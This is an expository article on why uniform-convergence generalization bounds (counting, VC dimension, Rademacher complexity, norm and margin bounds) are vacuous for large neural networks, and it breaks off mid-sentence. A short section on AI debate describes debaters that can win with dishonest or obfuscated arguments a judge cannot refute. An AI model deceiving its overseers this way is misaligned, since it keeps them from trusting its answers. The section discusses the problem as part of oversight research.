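# Why uniform-convergence bounds are vacuous for overparameterized neural networks

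## What is a generalization bound, and when is it vacuous?

A generalization bound is a mathematical upper limit on how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. Such bounds come from statistical learning theory, which studies when people can trust a rule inferred from examples. The theory gives useful bounds for simple models. Neural networks, however, compute their outputs from millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and for them the standard formulas often give limits above 100 percent error, even though networks of this size routinely do well on new data.

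### What a bound compares

Guarantees about new examples require an assumption about where examples come from, usually that all training and future examples are drawn independently from the same data distribution, a fixed probability distribution over pairs of an input x and its correct label y. The loss of a function f on such a pair measures how badly f does on it. For classification, the loss is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The training error of f, written ê(f), is its average loss over the m training examples. Its true error, e(f), is its average loss over the whole distribution, which under this 0-1 loss is the probability that f gets the next example wrong. We can't compute e(f) exactly because we don't know the whole distribution.

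The generalization error of f is e(f) − ê(f). In their machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) call it the generalization gap and base their chapter on the tautology that true error equals training error plus the gap. Training can often reduce a large network's training error to zero, and the true error then equals the gap. A generalization bound gives an upper limit on the gap that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample. The small number δ, often 0.05, allows for samples that misrepresent the distribution.

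### One function, fixed in advance

Suppose somebody writes down f before seeing any data. Each training example is then like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability e(f), and ê(f) is the fraction of wrongs in m tosses. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray from its expected value:

P( |e(f) − ê(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

The factor of 2 is there because the average can stray upward or downward. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a promise that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

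|e(f) − ê(f)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

With 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, ln(2/0.05) is about 3.69. Dividing this by 20,000 and taking the square root gives a margin of 0.014. At that confidence level, a function that errs on 3 percent of the examples therefore has a true error of at most about 4.4 percent. With only 100 examples the margin is 0.14, because making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data. The margin doesn't depend on f, so it is the same for a one-line rule and a network with a trillion weights, provided that neither was chosen using the sample.

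### Functions chosen by looking at the data

Hoeffding's inequality requires the function to be fixed before the sample is drawn, but training picks a function to fit the sample. In the doctoral thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Vaishnavh Nagarajan explains why the inequality therefore can't be applied to the trained function. Every function has its own set of bad samples, on which its training error is far from its true error. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that each of these sets is improbable, but it doesn't identify the samples in each set. Because training picks the function after seeing the sample, it may always pick one for which that sample is bad.

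Suppose there are ten distinct inputs, a fair coin flip decides each label, in training and in future data, and the class contains 1,024 functions, one for each way of labelling the ten inputs. Every function has a true error of one half, because nothing predicts a fair coin. A function fixed in advance fits all ten training labels with probability 1 in 1,024. But some function in the class always fits them perfectly, and a procedure that minimizes training error will find it. The gap between that function's training error and true error is therefore 0.5 on every sample, whereas Hoeffding's inequality, wrongly applied to it, would put the gap below 0.43 with 95 percent confidence. The inequality holds for each function fixed in advance, but it doesn't account for choosing a function based on the training labels.

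The repair is to demand closeness for all the functions at once. Let H be a finite hypothesis class, meaning the set of functions among which training chooses, and write |H| for the number of its members. For each h in H, call it a bad event if the training error and true error of h differ by ε or more. Hoeffding's inequality caps the probability of each bad event at 2 exp(−2mε²). The union bound, an elementary fact of probability, is that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. So the chance that any function in H has a misleading training error is at most 2|H| exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h in H simultaneously:

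|e(h) − ê(h)| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

Zhao (2026) proves the bound this way in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. Because the bound holds for every function in the class, it holds for whichever one training returns, however training finds it. The term ln|H| accounts for the search over the class, and its effect is small at first. With 10,000 examples, choosing among a million functions raises the limit only from 0.014 to 0.030. In the toy case the limit is 0.73, which is true but not very useful.

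Part of the looseness comes from the union bound itself. Two nearly identical functions go wrong on nearly the same samples, yet the sum charges for both in full. Functions with no training errors at all do get a better rate. Zhao's argument is that a function with true error above ε survives m examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than exp(−εm). Summing over the class, any h with zero training error has

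e(h) ≤ ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / m

For a million functions and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.0017. It applies to large networks when they fit their training data exactly, as they usually do, but it exceeds 1 and is therefore vacuous once ln|H| exceeds m.

The general property behind these results is uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, define the uniform convergence bound of a class H as the smallest number ε_unif that satisfies

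P( sup |e(h) − ê(h)| ≤ ε_unif ) ≥ 1 − δ

where "sup" stands for the largest difference found anywhere in H. The absolute value makes this a two-sided bound. It counts a function whose training error is much too high as a failure, just like one whose training error is much too low. A one-sided bound limits only e(h) − ê(h), and this is all that a user of the model needs, though Nagarajan and Kolter note that nearly all the existing techniques are two-sided.

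A single function in H with a large gap makes ε_unif large, even if training would never return that function. The gap of the function that training does return may be far smaller. When the weights are real numbers, the class is infinite, so theorists replace ln|H| with other measures of richness, such as the VC dimension or the Rademacher complexity. The bound keeps the same general form, which Hardt and Recht summarize as the square root of the ratio of complexity to sample size.

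### When a bound is vacuous

A bound based on counting functions becomes vacuous even for small networks. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, a network with p weights has at most 2^(32p) different settings, so ln|H| is at most about 22p. With this value and 10,000 examples, the two-sided bound exceeds 1 at roughly 900 weights, a tiny network by modern standards.

Hardt and Recht discuss a realistic example, an image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters trained on 50,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes of object. At 32 bits a weight, the finite-class formula bounds its generalization error at about 19, or 1,900 percent. When trained without the usual measures against overfitting, the network classified every training picture and 85.75 percent of the test pictures correctly, so the actual gap was about 14 percentage points.

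An upper limit of 1,900 percent on an error rate is vacuous. The theorem is correct, but it tells us nothing new because an error rate can never exceed 100 percent. Definitions of "vacuous" differ slightly. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives an error limit above 100 percent as the typical example, and *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) extends this to any limit above the largest value the loss can take. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter test, under which a bound is vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than guessing labels at random.

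An error bound can be below 100 percent and still be worse than guessing. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, a bound of 60 percent is worse than the 50 percent error of a coin flip. With ten equally common classes, where guessing fails 90 percent of the time, the same bound is informative. Language models need a different baseline because their loss, measured in bits per token (a word or fragment of a word), has no maximum. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses the loss from random guessing, which is 15.6 bits per token for GPT-2 Small and 18.0 for Gemma-2B, two small language models. Comparing the bound with guessing seems the right test for anybody who has to rely on a model, since they could always guess instead. "Vacuous" is best read as covering both bounds that exceed the maximum possible error and bounds that are no better than guessing,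 because neither kind adds anything to what was known without data.

The bound on the true error is the training error plus the limit on the generalization error, so whether it is vacuous depends on both. A limit of 0.7 is informative for a ten-class model with zero training error, since random guessing has an error of 0.9. If the training error is 0.4, the bound on the true error becomes 1.1, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1.

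A bound can be loose without being vacuous. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) studies networks whose weights vary at random around trained values, using a two-class version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The paper uses the training data alone to derive upper limits of 16 to 22 percent on the networks' true error. Fresh data put the limit at around 3 percent. The bounds were five to seven times too high, but they still showed that the networks had learned something, which a vacuous bound cannot do.

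A network with a vacuous bound may still perform well. An upper limit of 1,900 percent is compatible with a true error of zero, 14 percent or 90 percent. The bound is vacuous because of the method used to prove it, and a different method may give a tighter bound for the same network.

### Explaining and certifying

People want generalization bounds for different purposes, and much confusion about vacuous bounds comes from mixing these up. Someone about to deploy a model wants a certificate, which is an upper limit on the error rate that holds at a stated level of confidence. A scientist may want to know why a network with 1.6 million weights, trained on 50,000 examples, learned a good function when so many bad ones would have fitted the data equally well.

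A simple way to certify a network's error is to set aside 10,000 labelled examples, train on the rest, and measure the error on the examples set aside. The trained model does not depend on those held-out examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies and the margin is 0.014, however large the network. If a team trains 1,000 models and keeps the one with the best held-out score, it has used the held-out data to choose, and the single-model margin no longer applies. As long as the scores played no part in producing the 1,000 candidates, the finite-class bound covers the choice and the margin grows to 0.023. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) gives a guarantee of this sort for models that may depend on the training data but not on the validation data, and finds it tight enough for practical use at 10,000 examples.

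The recipe does not explain generalization, because it amounts to saying that the model does well on unseen data because it did well on unseen data. Gastpar and colleagues call it a post hoc measurement that gives little insight into why an algorithm generalizes. Nagarajan's thesis proposes to exclude it with the rule that an explanation should use no more information than the learner had. That rule is why so much of the literature requires bounds to be computed from the training data alone.

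Researchers disagree about whether a bound must also be small to explain generalization. Dziugaite and Roy hold that it logically must, because a bound above 1 does not establish that the model generalizes at all. The thesis allows that a bound far above 1 may still be instructive if it rises and falls with the real gap as the network gets wider, the sample gets larger or the labels get noisier. Certification clearly requires a small bound, because a bound of 1,900 percent certifies nothing, even if it tracks the real gap.

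The held-out method also has limits. Someone who knows the right answers must label the examples, which costs money, and the examples set aside for measurement could have been used for training. Like every bound above, the method assumes that future examples come from the same distribution as past ones.

### The case of AI debate

AI debate, first proposed in 2018, is a method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot easily judge. Two systems take turns arguing for opposing answers. A judge, who was a human in the original scheme, reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that false claims are easier to attack than to defend, which would make honesty the winning strategy, but this is not guaranteed. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a major obstacle, the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater can easily produce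 a dishonest argument that its opponent cannot efficiently refute.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier theory mostly analysed the debate game for a known judge and ignored that debaters have to learn how to play it. Their model counts lost verdicts and wrong answers separately. This distinction matters for any certificate because a debater can win while giving wrong answers and making claims it has reason to think false. An honest debater, in the sense used here, does neither.

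Suppose that debate training on m questions has produced a debater, a network with far more than m weights, that appeared honest on those questions. Whether anyone can put a usefully low upper limit on how often it will be dishonest on new questions depends partly on whether any bound for such a network is non-vacuous. It also depends on whether anyone can score honesty on the training questions, since the judge's verdict records only who won.

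## Why do VC and Rademacher bounds exceed one for large networks?

The finite-class bound measures the richness of a class by counting its functions. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are finer measures, but for large networks they also give bounds of 1 or more, because these networks can fit almost any labels, including random ones.

### Counting the settings of the weights

Large models commonly use 16 bits per parameter instead of 32. For p parameters, ln|H| is then at most 16p ln 2, and the finite-class bound becomes

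|e(h) − ê(h)| ≤ √( (16p ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

For a billion parameters, 16p ln 2 is about 11.1 billion. With 100,000 training examples, the denominator is 200,000, the ratio is about 55,000, and its square root is about 235. At 95 percent confidence, the confidence term adds only 3.69 to the 11.1 billion.

By the same formula, a network with a billion parameters would need about 5.5 billion examples to bring the bound down to 1 and about 555 billion to bring it down to 0.1. Even if each parameter were stored in a single bit, the bound with 100,000 examples would still be 59.

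Counting weight settings overstates the richness of a class, because different settings can give the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights but none of the outputs. The count is also infinite when the weights are real-valued. Counting the ways the class can label a set of points avoids both problems.

### VC dimension

The VC dimension is named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who linked it to uniform convergence in 1971. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition. A class of yes-or-no functions shatters a set of k points if its functions produce all 2^k possible labellings of those points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large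 sets.

A straight line in the plane can classify points by labelling everything on one side "yes" and everything on the other side "no". Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight possible labellings, and lines can produce all of them, because a line can leave the three points together or cut off any one corner. No set of four points has this property. If the points are the corners of a four-sided figure, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, no line separates it from them. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3.

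A line in the plane also has three parameters, but VC dimension does not always equal the number of parameters. Zhao gives the example of sgn(sin(ax)), a class of functions with one parameter, a, and infinite VC dimension. For any pattern of labels on suitably chosen points, some large value of a makes the wave oscillate fast enough to produce it.

The VC dimension enters a bound through a count of labellings. If a class has VC dimension d, then on m points, with m larger than d, it can produce at most (em/d)^d different labellings, where e here is the constant 2.718. On 10,000 points, lines in the plane produce at most about 740 billion labellings out of 2^10,000 conceivable ones. The class is infinite, yet on those points it is no richer than a finite class with 740 billion members, whose logarithm is only 27. The proof of the bound compares the training sample with a second, imaginary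 sample of the same size, so only the labellings of 2m points matter, and the union bound needs to cover only those. In Zhao's version, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h in H,

e(h) ≤ ê(h) + √( C (d ln(m/d) + ln(1/δ)) / m )

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the class. The bound is useful when m is much larger than d. If the class can shatter 2m points, the number of labellings is 2^(2m). Its logarithm then grows as fast as the sample does, so more data no longer shrinks the ratio under the square root. With the tail estimate in Zhao's proof, the limit comes out at 1.67 or more.

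Most theory of neural networks concerns units that compute the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For ReLU networks with W weights and L layers, Bartlett and colleagues prove that the largest possible VC dimension lies between

c · W L log(W/L) and C · W L log W

for some constants c and C. For any realistic depth the two expressions agree up to a constant factor, which settles how the VC dimension grows. The lower bound concerns the richest network of a given size, so a particular architecture may fall short of it. Still, the result rules out any hope that the VC dimension of deep networks in general is far smaller than their number of weights. It can be larger.

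Their proof shows how a network can shatter more points than it has weights. It takes a grid of points with n columns and k rows, gives each point an arbitrary yes-or-no label, and stores the k labels of each column as the binary digits of a single weight. For any point, the first layer selects the weight for its column, and the later layers extract that weight's digits one group at a time until they reach the one for the point's row. The network can therefore reproduce any labelling of all n × k points, although its number of weights grows only like n + k when it extracts one digit at a time.

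This trick needs weights with many digits. A network with p weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^(16p) settings and can produce at most that many labellings, so its VC dimension is at most 16p. On real computers, the VC dimension can therefore be smaller than the parameter count only to the extent that the architecture doesn't use its bits to shatter more points.

### Why a guarantee for every distribution needs the VC dimension

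No proof can remove d from the bound if the guarantee has to hold for every data distribution. Zhao shows why with a no-free-lunch argument. Suppose a class shatters a million points, and inputs are drawn uniformly from those points. The correct labels could be any string of a million bits, and for every such string the class contains a function with zero error. A learner with 50,000 examples has seen at most 5 percent of the points, and their labels carry no information about the others. Averaged over the possible labellings, it errs on half of the remaining 95 percent, so its average true error is at least 47.5 percent even if it fits all its training examples.

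*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016), which covers ordinary learners as well as quantum ones, proves a quantitative version. A learner that must come within ε of the best function in the class, on every distribution and with probability 1 − δ, needs a number of examples of order

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

With the paper's explicit constants, a class of VC dimension d = 1 million needs about 1.6 million examples on the hardest distribution to come within ε = 0.1 of the best function's error on average. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) reviews earlier results showing that minimizing the training error achieves this rate, so the figure has the right order of magnitude as both an upper and a lower bound. If some function in the class has zero error, the requirement drops to order d/ε. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against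 Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives upper and lower bounds for that case, both also linear in d.

These results about learning also apply to uniform convergence. If training error and true error were within ε/2 of each other for every function in the class, the function with the lowest training error would have true error within ε of the best in the class. With too few examples, this is impossible on some distributions, so on those distributions the two errors must differ by more than ε/2 for at least one function.

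The hard distribution in such a proof is artificial and nothing like photographs and their labels, because its labels follow no pattern. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes the central theorem of the field as a relation between four quantities: VC dimension, sample size, accuracy and confidence. Because the theorem doesn't take the data distribution into account, it is very general, but its bounds are very pessimistic for easy data.

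### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity depends on the inputs that actually occur. Given a sample of m inputs, flip a fair coin for each and write σ_i = +1 or −1 for the outcome. Let the functions in H also answer +1 or −1. The complexity of H on that sample is

R(H) = E_σ [ sup_h (1/m) Σ σ_i h(x_i) ]

The product σ_i h(x_i) is +1 where h matches the coin flip σ_i and −1 where it doesn't, so the sum divided by m is the fraction of matches minus the fraction of mismatches. The supremum is this value for the function in H that best matches the flips, and E_σ averages it over all possible flips. A class with a single function has complexity 0, since one fixed function matches half the flips on average. A class with the two functions "always +1" and "always −1" has complexity of about 0.08 on 100 inputs, because one of the two always agrees with the majority of the flips. A class that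 shatters the sample has complexity 1, the maximum.

The corresponding bound in Zhao's monograph is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

sup_h |e(h) − ê(h)| ≤ 2 R_err + √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

R_err is the same kind of average, but it uses each function's errors (1 for a mistake, 0 otherwise) instead of its answers, and it also averages over samples. It might help with deep networks because a class that can shatter some contrived set of points may still be unable to match random labels on natural images. This can be tested by training a network on natural images with random labels.

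### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran this experiment. They used CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. They trained the networks on six versions of the data:

- the original images with their true labels;
- partially corrupted labels, where each label became a random class with a chosen probability;
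- entirely random labels;
- shuffled pixels, with one random rearrangement applied to every image;
- random pixels, with a different rearrangement for each image;
- Gaussian noise in place of the images, with the same mean and variance as the real pixels.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and two fully connected networks. The convolutional networks were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, and the fully connected ones had one and three hidden layers of 512 units. The ImageNet experiments used the full Inception V3. All the networks were trained by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. The training settings were the same for random labels as for true ones.

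The networks fitted the noise in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. Results are in percent, and the range for true labels covers runs with and without the usual measures against overfitting. Hardt and Recht's example uses the first network.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75–89.31 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
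| Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 82.00–83.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07–81.22 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39–53.35 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39–50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Test accuracy on random labels is about 10 percent, the same as guessing, because the labels have no pattern to learn. On ImageNet, Inception V3 reached 95.20 percent training accuracy on random labels, and Zhang and colleagues thought tuning the hyperparameters might have raised it to 100 percent.

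Fitting noise took longer than fitting real data by only a small constant factor. Networks also fitted random pixels and Gaussian noise, and they began to converge on these sooner than on real images with random labels. This may be because noise images differ more from one another than natural images of the same class do, which makes it easier to assign them arbitrary labels. As the share of corrupted labels increased, the networks still fitted every training set perfectly, but their test error rose steadily to 90 percent, the error rate of random guessing. At intermediate levels, they had therefore learned the pattern in the remaining correct labels while memorizing the corrupted ones.

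These numbers set a minimum value for many generalization bounds, whatever complexity measure they use. Suppose a bound on Inception's generalization error depends only on the architecture, the training algorithm, the images and their number. If it is valid, it must also hold when the labels are random. The gap between training and test accuracy is then about 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least about 0.90. It has the same value for the true labels, although the real gap is then about 14 points. On a ten-class task, a bound of 0.90 guarantees nothing better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection to uniform stability, which measures how much a trained model's loss can change when one training example is replaced, because it also does not depend on the labels.

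### From random labels to a complexity near 1

For Rademacher complexity, the lower bound follows from the definition. In a two-class task, random labels are coin flips. A network that fits all of them has σ_i h(x_i) = +1 for every i, so the average in the formula is 1. The supremum over the class is at least the value for the trained network and can't exceed 1, so it equals 1 for these labels. If training succeeds on nearly every draw of random labels, the average over draws is also close to 1. Matching only 95 percent of the labels still gives 0.90.

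The bound depends on R_err, the complexity of the errors. Because the class can produce any labelling of the sample, it contains a function that errs only where the coin shows +1. About half the coins show +1, so R_err is at least about 0.5. The bound on the gap is twice R_err plus a term that equals 0.006 for 50,000 examples at 95 percent confidence, which gives about 1.006.

Zhang and colleagues used datasets with ten and 1,000 classes, and they infer the two-class result because they expect networks to behave the same way there. They also tried far fewer labellings than the definition of Rademacher complexity averages over. Neither limitation seems serious, since the labels were drawn at random and every unregularized network on CIFAR-10 fitted at least 99 percent of them.

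Their paper also contains a proof that needs no experiment. For any n distinct inputs with d coordinates each, a ReLU network with two layers and 2n + d weights can produce any labels at all. It computes

c(x) = Σ_j w_j · max(a·x − b_j, 0)

The vector a, which has d entries, projects each input onto a line and is chosen so that no two inputs land on the same point. The first of the n thresholds b_j lies below all the projected inputs, and each of the others lies between two neighbouring ones. The lowest input then activates only the first unit, so w_1 can be set to make the output match that input's label. The next input activates the first two units, and with w_1 fixed, w_2 can be set to match the second label. Continuing up the line in this way gives weights that fit all n labels.

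Zhang and colleagues cropped the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to 28 × 28 pixels with three colour channels, so d is 2,352 and the construction needs 102,352 weights. Inception has about 16 times as many. Since the construction works for every labelling, this small network shatters the training set, and its Rademacher complexity on those images is exactly 1. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent would find such weights, but the experiments show that it does for ordinary architectures.

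### Does regularization shrink the class?

One reply is that the class in these calculations is too large, because practitioners use regularization to discourage overfitting. Zhang and colleagues examined three kinds: data augmentation, which trains on randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the images; weight decay, which penalizes large weights; and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

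With the default weight decay, Inception and the network with three hidden layers still fitted 100 percent of the random CIFAR-10 labels, and the network with one hidden layer fitted 99.21 percent. Inception fitted 99.93 percent with random cropping and 99.28 percent with flips and rotations, after longer training. On ImageNet, Inception V3 with both dropout and weight decay fitted 91.18 percent of the random labels. Only AlexNet failed to converge on random labels with weight decay.

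AlexNet's failure to fit noise when trained with weight decay may mean that weight decay confines some networks to a simpler class. This is weak evidence, though, because training can fail to find a function that the restricted class contains. Weight decay also explains little of AlexNet's success on real data. Without data augmentation, AlexNet scored 76.07 percent on the true test images without weight decay and 77.36 percent with it, so the version that could fit noise generalized almost as well as the one that couldn't.

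Regularization had a larger effect on ImageNet, but again did not account for generalization. Test accuracy with true labels was 77.84 percent with all three regularizers, 72.95 percent with data augmentation alone, and 59.80 percent with none. Guessing would score 0.1 percent.

### How much can language models memorize?

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how many bits of noise small GPT-style models can store. They trained the models on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence carries 704 bits of information, and no sequence helps to predict another. If a trained model makes it possible to encode a training sequence in 100 bits, the model must be storing the other 604. The team added up these savings over the training set and enlarged the set until the total stopped rising, at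 about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage. These figures are lower limits on capacity, because gradient descent may miss parameter settings that store more.

Measurements from 2026 vary with the method. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, found 3.95 bits per parameter when they retrained all the weights of a small model. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, used random facts of the form "subject, relation, object" and found 2.04 to 2.19 bits on their larger datasets. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits for small transformers. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*,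 estimate 0.5 to 1 bit with random binary sequences, some of which appeared far more often than others. Part of the spread comes from training length. Tan and colleagues measured 14 to 34 percent less when they stopped after 16,000 steps instead of 256,000.

The spread hardly matters here. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can hold 3.6 billion bits, while the answers to 100,000 yes-or-no questions take up only 100,000 bits. Even at half a bit per parameter, it could hold those answers 5,000 times over. Wasted storage also accounts for little of the bound's vacuousness. Replacing the 16 bits per parameter in the opening calculation with 3.6 lowers the limit from 235 to 112, still far above one. This substitution isn't rigorous, because a measured capacity doesn't limit the number of functions in a class, but it gives a fair idea of what a tighter count could achieve.

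Memorizing may take even fewer parameters than these figures suggest. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer can memorize N labelled sequences with a number of parameters that grows only as √N, up to logarithmic factors. In their experiments, the embedding table, which holds one list of numbers for each word or entity, grew in proportion to the number of facts, while the other parameters grew more slowly. The table made up 99 percent of all parameters for the largest dataset. This is why their count levels off at about 2 bits per parameter.

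Pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, differs because there are more training tokens than parameters. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. If tokens were independent examples and the loss ran from 0 to 1, the finite-class bound at 16 bits per parameter would be about 0.05. Neither condition holds, so this isn't a valid guarantee, but it shows that whether a counting bound is vacuous depends on the ratio of parameters to examples, not on model size alone.

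Later training stages, including any training by debate, typically use far fewer examples. They often freeze the original model and train only an adapter, a small set of added weights. Tan and colleagues estimate that a typical adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters has 40 million weights and can store at least 80 million bits. With 100,000 debate questions and 16 bits per weight, the finite-class bound for such an adapter is 47. Freezing the original model therefore lowers the bound from the hundreds, but the bound is still vacuous.

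### What random labels leave open

The experiments rule out explanations that give the same value for a network trained on true labels and one trained on noise. They don't rule out bounds that depend on the weights training produced, such as their size or the number of bits needed to describe them. Such a bound has to be large for the network that memorized random labels, because that network's true error is large, but it could be small for the network that learned from real ones. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple.

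Wilson (2025) replies in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that such measures had existed for decades. He argues that the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail because they penalize a class for every function it contains, including those that training would never choose when the data have a pattern. PAC-Bayes bounds and their relatives instead depend on how strongly a preference fixed in advance favours the function that training returns. Wilson points out that Dziugaite and Roy's bound behaves as a good measure should, since it is informative for handwritten digits with true labels and vacuous for digits with random ones.

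He also argues that none of this is peculiar to neural networks. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, can also fit CIFAR-10 with altered labels perfectly, and its accuracy on new images declines gradually as the share of altered labels grows. Zhang and colleagues had found something similar with a kernel method, which amounts to solving one large system of linear equations. It can fit any labels on the MNIST digits, so its Rademacher complexity is as high as any network's, yet with the true labels its test error was only 1.2 percent.

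Wilson is right that the 2016 experiments did not refute bounds of this kind. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both reject the capacity of the whole class as an explanation for generalization. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, also hold that ordinary uniform convergence does not explain these networks. They conjecture that a trained network splits into a simple part that predicts, to which uniform convergence still applies, and a complex part that fits the noise with little harm to prediction.

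Tan and colleagues provide direct evidence that what a network stores depends on how it was trained as well as on its capacity. They trained identical adapters on 2,000 addition problems, using either supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model the right answers, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that only rewards the model's own correct answers. Both methods reached about 94 percent accuracy on new problems, but the supervised adapters stored about 193 bits specific to their training examples, and the GRPO adapters about 57. On a second task, with secret codes planted in the training data, supervised training stored most of the two-digit codes. GRPO stored none, because the model rarely produced a code by chance and so almost never earned a reward for one. The two sets of adapters belong to the same hypothesis class, so their VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are identical,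 and only a quantity computed from the trained weights could distinguish them.

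## Do bounds based on weight norms and margins do better?

Some bounds use two quantities that can be computed from a trained network, the size of its weights and the margin by which it gets its training examples right. These bounds improve on those based on VC dimension in that they are larger for a network that memorized random labels than for one that learned a pattern. But they are generally still vacuous for deep networks, and in some experiments they grow as the training set grows.

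The margin on an example is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. A positive margin means that the answer is right, and a large one means that small changes to the weights won't alter it. The margin is no use by itself, because doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every margin without changing any answer. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* shows that a bound based on the raw margin would therefore be invalid, since rescaling the network could make the bound arbitrarily small. Dividing the size of the weights by the margin removes the problem.

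### The linear case

The calculation is short for a linear classifier, which outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x. Its margin on an example with label y is y(w·x). Suppose every input x has length at most B, and the class contains every such classifier with w of length at most Λ. The inputs can have any number of coordinates, including far more than m, the number of examples.

For given coin flips σ_i, the w that matches them best points in the direction of Σ σ_i x_i and has the full length Λ. The Rademacher complexity of the scores is therefore

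R = (Λ/m) · E‖Σ σ_i x_i‖ ≤ ΛB/√m

The inequality holds because the sum is a random walk. The cross terms σ_iσ_j average to zero, so the average squared length of the sum equals the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs. A walk of m random steps of length B typically ends about B√m from its start.

The next step turns scores into errors. The ramp loss is 1 for a negative margin and 0 for a margin of γ or more, and it falls in a straight line in between. Its slope is at most 1/γ, so the complexity of the losses is at most R/γ. A general lemma from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every w in the class,

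e(w) ≤ ê_γ(w) + 2ΛB/(γ√m) + 3√( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

where ê_γ(w) is the fraction of training examples with a margin of γ or less. The number of coordinates doesn't appear. Λ has to be fixed before training, but applying the bound to a series of values such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 costs only a small logarithmic term, so in practice one can use the length of the trained w.

Memorizing noise makes this bound vacuous. Suppose the labels are coin flips and w still gives every example a margin of at least γ. The margins then add up to at least mγ, and their sum equals w·Σ y_i x_i. Because the labels are random, Σ y_i x_i is a random walk with a length of about B√m, so the sum of the margins is at most about B√m times the length of w. The length of w must therefore be at least about γ√m/B, which makes the middle term of the bound at least about 2. If instead one direction separates the two classes with a margin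 of 0.2 on inputs of length 1, a w of length 5 achieves a margin of 1 however many examples there are. With 10,000 examples, the middle term is 0.1 and the full bound on the true error, at 95 percent confidence, is 0.14.

### The factors in the deep-network bounds

A deep network multiplies its input by L weight matrices in turn, with ReLU units in between. The spectral norm of a matrix W, ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which W can multiply a vector's length. ReLU units never increase distances, so the product of the spectral norms limits how much the network can magnify a change in its input. The Frobenius norm, ‖W‖_F, is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries.

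Two groups published bounds of this kind in the summer of 2017: Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, and Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*. Nagarajan and Kolter write both in a common form. Without constants and logarithms, the amount to add to ê_γ is

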